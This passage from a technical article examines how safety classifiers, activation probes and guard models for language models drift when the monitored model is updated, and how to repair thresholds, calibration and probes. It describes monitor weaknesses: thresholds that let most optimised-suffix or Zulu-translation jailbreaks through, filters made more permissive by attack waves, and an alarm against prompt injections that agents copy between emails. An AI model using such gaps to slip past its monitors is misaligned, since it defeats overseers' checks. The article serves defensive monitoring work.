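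The effect of a change of traffic can also depend on its direction. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) moved probes and their 5% thresholds between VSCBench and MSSBench, two benchmarks that pair images with requests. They used probes at four depths in each of two vision-language models and left the models unchanged. Thresholds set on VSCBench gave FPRs of 1.7% to 13.6% on MSSBench, while thresholds set on MSSBench gave FPRs of 55.0% to 79.5% on VSCBench.

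These probes had also largely lost their ability to tell harmful from harmless items on the new benchmark, where their AUROC was 0.48 to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues refitted the thresholds, which brought the FPR back to about 5%, but average detection was then only 6% to 14%. They refitted and tested the thresholds on the same harmless items, so only the detection rate is informative.

### When the attacks change

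The mix of attacks also changes over time, which affects the TPR. Filling the four cells with harmful prompts instead of harmless ones separates this effect from the effect of changing the model.

Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK show how much the TPR can depend on the type of attack. The table gives the TPR on two models, at thresholds refitted to a 5% FPR on ToxicChat.

| Type of attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
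|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from real users | 96% | 94% |
| Attacks based on translation into Zulu | 3% | 75% |

The difference between the two models is very small on jailbreaks from real users but very large on the Zulu attacks. The detector has its own reference prompts and threshold on each model, so this comparison doesn't test a transferred threshold. But it shows that one model's TPR on a familiar kind of attack can be a poor guide to how the models compare on another kind.

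A small change in the threshold can also let through most attacks of one type. For attacks on Llama 2 that add an optimised ending to the prompt, MTK's TPR was 11% at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. The attacks had similar scores, most of them just below the stricter threshold. An operator who raises a threshold slightly to suit new traffic could therefore miss most attacks of one type while the average TPR falls only a little.

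### Replaying stored responses

Running the same prompts through both models doesn't hold the text constant for a classifier that reads responses, because the new model writes different responses. If the classifier is a probe, its scores can change both because the new model has different activations for the same text and because it writes different text.

The operator can separate these effects by replaying the old model's responses. The new model reads each old prompt followed by the old model's stored response, without generating anything, and the operator records the new model's activations. In another invented example, an operator uses the same prompts for three runs and counts false alarms on harmless responses.

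| Run | Text written by | Activations from | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old model | Old model | 1.0% |
| 2 | Old model | New model | 1.2% |
| 3 | New model | New model | 4.0% |

Only the activations change between runs 1 and 2, and the FPR hardly moves. In run 3, the new model writes its own responses, and the FPR more than triples from run 2. A threshold refitted on the replayed responses would therefore still be wrong for the new model's own text. If run 2 had given 3.8%, the cause would instead have been how the new model represents the same text.

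Stored responses keep their labels, so the operator can also measure the TPR in run 2 without new labels, but run 3 requires them. Passing the new model's responses through the old model completes the four cells and shows whether the effect of the new text depends on which model processes it.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, which can distort the comparison. Even the old model would write somewhat different responses a second time. If the old model is still available, a second set of its responses shows how much the false positive rate varies because of this randomness alone.

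The set of harmless responses can also change. When the new model refuses a harmful request that the old model answered, the refusal counts as a harmless response, but it may repeat some of the request's alarming words. The operator can remove this effect by comparing only prompts where both models' responses are harmless, and can report the new refusals separately.

Finally, the probe has to read from the same positions in every run. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that probes for a text's authorship changed little when they read activations within the text. From the middle layers onward, the two versions differed in the activations after the text. A replay that stops at the last word of a response could therefore miss a change that affects a probe reading the chat template tokens after that word.

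A guard model that reads only text doesn't need run 2. If the guard stays the same, it gives a stored response the same score whichever model is in use, so any difference in scores between the old and new responses comes from the text. If the operator replaces the guard at the same time, scoring the stored responses with the new guard isolates the effect of that change.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* shows how much an unchanged alarm's flag rate can depend on the text it checks. The study tests DonkeyRail, which flags an AI agent's reply if it is too similar to the emails the agent has just read. The alarm is meant to catch malicious instructions that agents copy from message to message. The models GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol each wrote 192 harmless replies to the same kinds of requests. With the threshold at 0.5 for both models, DonkeyRail flagged 70 of Luna's replies (36%) and 98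 of Sol's (51%).

Sol triggered more false alarms because it followed instructions better. Half of the tasks asked the agent to quote an email or reuse it as a template. Sol copied the text in full in 93 of these 96 replies, and Luna in only 30. The alarm flagged all of these copies. An upgrade from Luna to Sol would have raised the false positive rate without any fault in the alarm or the new model.

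The study also set stricter thresholds using another 192 harmless replies from each model, and these produced no false alarms on those replies. On the test replies, which came from new request templates and emails in new formats, the alarm flagged 15 of Luna's 192 (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

The study applied its rule to each model's own replies, so these two figures evidently come from two thresholds, not from one threshold moved from Luna to Sol, although the paper doesn't give their values. Each threshold failed on the model whose replies were used to set it, so the likely cause is the change of templates and formats. Since both changed together, the study can't show which mattered more. In an earlier run, where the test requests used the same templates as the requests for setting the threshold, the stricter threshold caused no false alarms, but it missed all 13 of Luna's replies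 that passed on a working malicious instruction.

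## Restoring the operating point and checking the repair

An operator who finds that the old threshold gives the wrong error rates can choose among five repairs, which need different data and fix different faults.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the threshold | Harmless items scored on the target model | The false positive rate (FPR) at one threshold |
| Map every score to an FPR | The same, but usually many more items | The FPR at every threshold, without changes by users |
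| Refit the probabilities | Labelled harmful and harmless items | The match between scores and probabilities |
| Realign the activations (probes only) | Unlabelled prompts run through both models | Separation lost because the activations moved |
| Retrain the classifier | Labelled harmful and harmless items | Any separation still present in what the classifier reads |

Refitting the threshold, mapping scores to FPRs and refitting probabilities all keep the items in the same order, apart from ties that one method of fitting probabilities creates. These repairs are enough for targets (a), (b) and (c) of the worked example. On target (d), only realigning the activations or retraining the classifier can raise the true positive rate (TPR) without causing more false alarms.

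### Refitting the threshold

Shire and Kim tested this repair on nine combinations of update and dataset. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold using the original 1% rule. On other harmless prompts, the FPR then averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times its target. A fresh sample of 1,000 harmless prompts worked equally well. These are averages over many random splits, so an operator with a single sample will see more error.

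The repair requires running 1,000 prompts through the new model once. The operator needs to have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores cannot be used for the repair.

Refitting the threshold may not return detection to its old level. The largest rise in FPR came from updating the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version. Before that update, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. Afterwards it caught 79.1% at the old threshold, but only because it was also flagging 15% of harmless prompts. Refitting lowered detection to 35.1%. On a second dataset, the same update lowered detection at a 1% FPR from 71.3% to 62.6%, although AUROC fell by only 0.004. In the other seven tests, detection after refitting was close to its old level or higher. Lee and colleagues' refitted thresholds recovered only part of what their probes had lost.

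Taking the 99th percentile of ordinary traffic without labeling it sets the threshold too high if some of that traffic is harmful. If 1% is harmful, harmful items fill much of the top 1% of scores. On the source model of the worked example, the threshold would then be 2.67 instead of 2.33, with an FPR of 0.38% and a TPR of 63%.

A better way to use unlabelled traffic is to measure the share that the old model flagged at the old threshold, then set the new model's threshold to flag the same share. Shire and Kim found that this kept the FPR at 98% to 109% of its target when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and detection fell to between about 20% and 32%. A wave of attacks during the rollout would therefore make the filter more permissive.

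Another label-free repair keeps the threshold and re-estimates the means and spreads that the probe uses to standardise its inputs. The FPR was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target when these were estimated from prompts that were half harmful, like the probe's training data. It rose to between 4.7 and 24 times the target when they were estimated from traffic that was 1% harmful, which was worse than no repair in eight of the nine tests. This is probably because the original means lay about midway between the two classes, so subtracting the mean of almost entirely harmless traffic instead raises every score by about half the distance between the classes.

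### Berlin's map from scores to false positive rates

A provider can refit its own threshold but not the ones that customers have written into their configuration files. Berlin changes the scores instead, so that a published score of 0.5 means an FPR of 0.1% in every release. The method works as follows:

1. Score a large set of harmless items with the new release and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
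2. Attach an FPR to each score. The obvious choice for the k-th highest of n scores is k/n, but that is slightly too high, so Berlin uses a standard approximation to the median, (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365).
3. Fit a curve through these pairs in which the score never rises as the FPR rises. Read off the score for about 10,000 FPRs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
4. Give each of those FPRs its published score from the fixed scale below.
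5. Fit a second curve that turns raw scores directly into published ones, and ship it with the classifier.

| FPR | Published score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.70 |
| 0.001% | 0.85 |
| 0.0001% | 0.95 |

Between these points, the published score is linear in the logarithm of the FPR, so a score of 0.4 means an FPR of 0.32%. The provider repeats the steps with each release's own scores and keeps the scale the same.

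On the source model of the worked example, a raw score of 2.326 becomes 0.30. On target (a), where all scores have risen by 1, a raw score of 3.326 becomes 0.30 and one of 2.326 becomes 0.11. A customer who flags at 0.30 gets an FPR of 1% on both models without changing the threshold.

That customer would also get an FPR of 1% on target (d), where detection has fallen from 75% to 20%. Scores on harmless inputs are the same there as on the source, so the map is the same too. Berlin states this limit and separately compares candidate releases by their TPR at a fixed FPR.

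Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of credit card transactions, fitting the map on 59,706 harmless ones and checking it on another 139,315.

| Target FPR | FPR on the held-out transactions | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% |

The relative error was therefore at most 2.3% down to an FPR of 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. The small error at 0.1% was partly luck, as in the 0.01% row discussed earlier. Only about 60 of the fitting transactions and 140 of the held-out ones lie beyond the 0.1% threshold, so chance alone would typically produce an error of about 15%. Another random split would probably give a larger error.

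The 0.01% row has another problem. Berlin writes that 24 of the fitting transactions share the highest score, which would make any FPR between zero and 0.04% impossible on that set. But the results table lists an FPR of 0.0100% for the same set.

The larger gap is that Berlin never tested a change of release. The experiment fits one map to one fraud detector, a logistic regression, on data from a single source, with no retrained version of the detector and no safety classifier. The method is designed to keep the score stable across releases, but this works only if production traffic resembles the harmless items used to fit the map. In the tests of changed traffic described earlier, thresholds set on curated prompts often failed to meet that condition.

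Berlin works for Cisco, which sells detectors of this kind and has an interest in assuring customers that updates won't disrupt them. The code was released on PyPI as *FPRCal* in July 2026, so other teams can try it on successive versions of their own classifiers. The package's demonstration uses the same card data.

A policy that combines detectors needs to be measured separately, as Cisco also points out. If two detectors each have an FPR of 0.1% at a threshold of 0.5, and a customer blocks anything that scores 0.5 or higher on either one, the combined FPR is between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on how often both flag the same harmless items.

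### Refitting the probabilities

Some operators choose a threshold as a probability, for example by weighing the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. When the scores change, they can use labelled items from the target model to fit a new formula that converts scores to probabilities. These items should not come from the classifier's training data, because the classifier tends to score that data more accurately than new data.

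Platt scaling fits the constants A and B in

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·s + B))

where s is the score and p the probability of harm. With only two constants, it needs relatively few examples, but it assumes that the curve has this shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, the guide to a widely used software library, recommends isotonic regression when there are more than about 1,000 examples, because it can overfit smaller sets.

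Platt scaling keeps every item in its place in the ranking. Isotonic regression can create ties, because it merges neighbouring scores wherever the higher ones contain a smaller share of harmful items than the lower ones. Applied to the ten ranked items in the section on AUROC, it gives:

| Ranks | Harmful items | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
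| 7 to 10 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.88 because three wrongly ordered pairs are now tied, and a tie counts as half. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) prove in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that isotonic regression never lowers AUROC on the data used for fitting, because the new ROC curve is the old one with every dent bridged by a straight line.

The classifier is no better at finding harmful items, and the operator has lost some control over which items are flagged because ten different scores have become four. No threshold can now flag rank 2 without also flagging rank 3. On real data, a large tied group near a strict threshold can make an FPR of 1% impossible to achieve.

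A mismatch in prevalence is a more serious problem. The old threshold in the worked example corresponds to a probability of about 11% when 1% of items are harmful. If the operator refits the probabilities on target (a) with the same prevalence, a threshold of 11% again gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. But half the items in a labelled set are often harmful. If the operator refits on such a set and doesn't correct for the difference in prevalence, the 11% threshold flags 21% of harmless items, more than twice as many as before the repair.

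Refitting the probabilities is a good repair when someone needs to read the scores as probabilities. If an operator only wants to restore the old false positive rate, refitting the threshold is simpler and requires no harmful examples.

### Realigning activations

When an update has moved a probe's activations in ways that mix the two classes' scores, the operator can try to undo the movement. They run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fit a matrix A that turns the new activations h into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe then reads A·h instead of h. Because this changes what the probe reads, it can restore the ranking as well as the scale. Similar maps can link models of different sizes: *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses one to carry probes from a 70-million-parameter model to one with 160 million.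 (The anchor method described earlier compares activations with reference examples instead of fitting a map.)

The main evidence for realignment comes from Duan, who tested frozen probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The four kinds of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. The high-stakes examples were synthetic. Duan trained each probe at six depths, five times per depth on different subsets of the data, and tested it after up to twelve updates. Five of the updates compressed the model, and seven fine-tuned it with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights.

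That makes 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Duan completed only 2,520 because some compressed versions of Gemma were not publicly available. A cell had a "big drop" if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and an "operational failure" if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits with a standard library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
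| Compression of the weights only, other methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Compression of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with a separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same adapters merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between compression and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. The exact percentages are less certain than one would expect from 2,520 cells, because all the fine-tuning results come from four adapters per model, and merging an adapter gives almost exactly the same result as keeping it separate.

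The damage also depended on what the probe was looking for. The next table pools all the updates.

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% FPR | Median change in recall at 5% FPR | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
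| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% |

Duan calls the personal information probes the most fragile, and they did lose the most AUROC and the most recall at a 5% FPR. At a 1% FPR, the high-stakes probes lost the most recall, although their AUROC barely changed. The personal information probes may have had less recall to lose at 1%, but Duan doesn't report the starting values needed to check this. All these recall figures use thresholds refitted after the update.

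In a smaller check on 12 cells, probes that read responses lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read prompts, so results for prompts may not carry over to responses.

Duan also tried to predict the losses before testing the updated model, using features such as the kind of update, the probe's depth and its original AUROC. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.67 to 0.72 on kinds of update, monitors or models left out of training, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past results. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to check first, not to replace the checks.

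The predictions concern AUROC, which is a weak guide to performance at a fixed threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, Shire and Kim found a rank correlation of only 0.37 between the fall in AUROC and the change in FPR, with an interval that included zero.

### Did realignment really repair every probe?

For the repair experiment, Duan ranked five remedies from least to most effort: no change, realignment without labels, score calibration, a small classifier trained on a few labels, and full retraining. Duan assigned each cell the first remedy that recovered at least half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70.

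Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair. Realignment fixed the other 111: 51 for personal information, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for requests to refuse. The update had lowered the personal information probes' AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15. Realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted on wrongly paired prompts made things worse, so the gain came from matching the two models' activations.

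This is strong evidence that realignment can restore a probe's ranking. Duan also reports that no cell needed score calibration, but this doesn't show that the old thresholds were fine, because the experiment judged repair by AUROC. Order-preserving calibration leaves AUROC unchanged, so under that criterion it can never recover any of the loss or be the least demanding remedy that works. After realignment, a probe could have had a perfect ranking and an FPR of 30% at its old threshold, and Duan's criterion would have counted it as repaired.

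The same doubt applies to the 105 cells that "needed no repair". Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to their own 18 main tests and found no stale probes, even though the FPR at the old threshold had at least doubled in ten of the tests and fallen by more than half in another. Compressing a model may also make its old threshold unreliable. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study in which pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, lowered the share of items a frozen probe flagged at a fixed threshold.

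Duan recorded expected calibration error, which could have revealed a shift in the scores, but the paper doesn't report whether this error changed. It also doesn't report the FPR achieved at an unchanged threshold.

Shire and Kim supplied the missing measurement using two kinds of map: a ridge regression, which is a linear fit that penalises large coefficients, and a Procrustes map, which may only rotate or reflect the activations. They fitted each map to 27 updates, including nine fine-tuned versions of one model, and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. Every probe met Duan's standard for AUROC with either map, as it had without any repair. But the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 updates with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map.

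Some of those thresholds had been working well without repair. In one group of nine updates, six had changed the FPR by less than 25%, and ridge realignment moved all six well off target. Regression tends to pull predictions towards the average, which would narrow the spread of the scores and could explain the error. Shire and Kim's tests of that explanation gave mixed results.

Realigning a probe is still reasonable when the ranking has been damaged, but the operator should then refit the threshold on the realigned scores. Refitting requires only harmless prompts.

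### When to retrain

If realignment doesn't restore the ranking, the operator needs labels to train a new probe. The new probe can find a direction that separates the classes in the target's activations, even when no simple map relates it to the old direction. It can't recover information that the target no longer represents at that layer, though another layer may still represent it. For a guard model, which has no activations to realign with the monitored model's, retraining is the only one of the five repairs that can restore lost separation.

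A retrained classifier needs a new threshold as well.

### Checking each repair

A refitted threshold or a map like Berlin's meets its target FPR on the fitting data by construction, so only fresh harmless items can confirm the new FPR. These items should come from current traffic, and there should be enough of them to measure a rate as low as the target. With a map, the operator should check the FPR at each published threshold that customers use.

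The operator also needs labelled harmful items to confirm that detection has returned, and should compare the TPR on them with the source model's TPR at the same FPR.

Each repair also has its own weak point to check:

| Repair | Additional check |
|---|---|
| Refitted threshold | The share of fresh harmless items flagged, with a lower limit as well as an upper one |
| Map from scores to FPRs | The rate for any policy that combines several detectors |
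| Refitted probabilities | The prevalence of the fitting data, and ties near the threshold |
| Realigned activations | Both error rates after refitting the threshold, on prompts not used to fit the map |
| Retrained classifier | Both error rates on items used neither for training nor for setting the threshold |

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) turns such checks into a rule for accepting or rejecting a repair. The paper's system responds to new kinds of attack on a safety classifier, but the rule works equally well after a change of model. The operator labels items that no part of the system has been trained on and uses some of them for the repair. The repair passes if, on a separate held-out set, recall has fallen by no more than a fixed tolerance and the share of harmless items blocked has risen by no more than a fixed tolerance. If no candidate repair passes, the operator labels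 more items, up to a set limit. If none has passed by then, the operator fine-tunes the classifier itself as a last resort.

If the operator in the worked example allows recall to fall by up to five percentage points and the FPR to rise by up to half a point, the refitted thresholds on (a), (b) and (c) would pass, and the one on (d) would fail on recall. An operator who tries several repairs should hold back some labelled items for a final test of the chosen repair, because the best of several results on the same items is probably partly luck.
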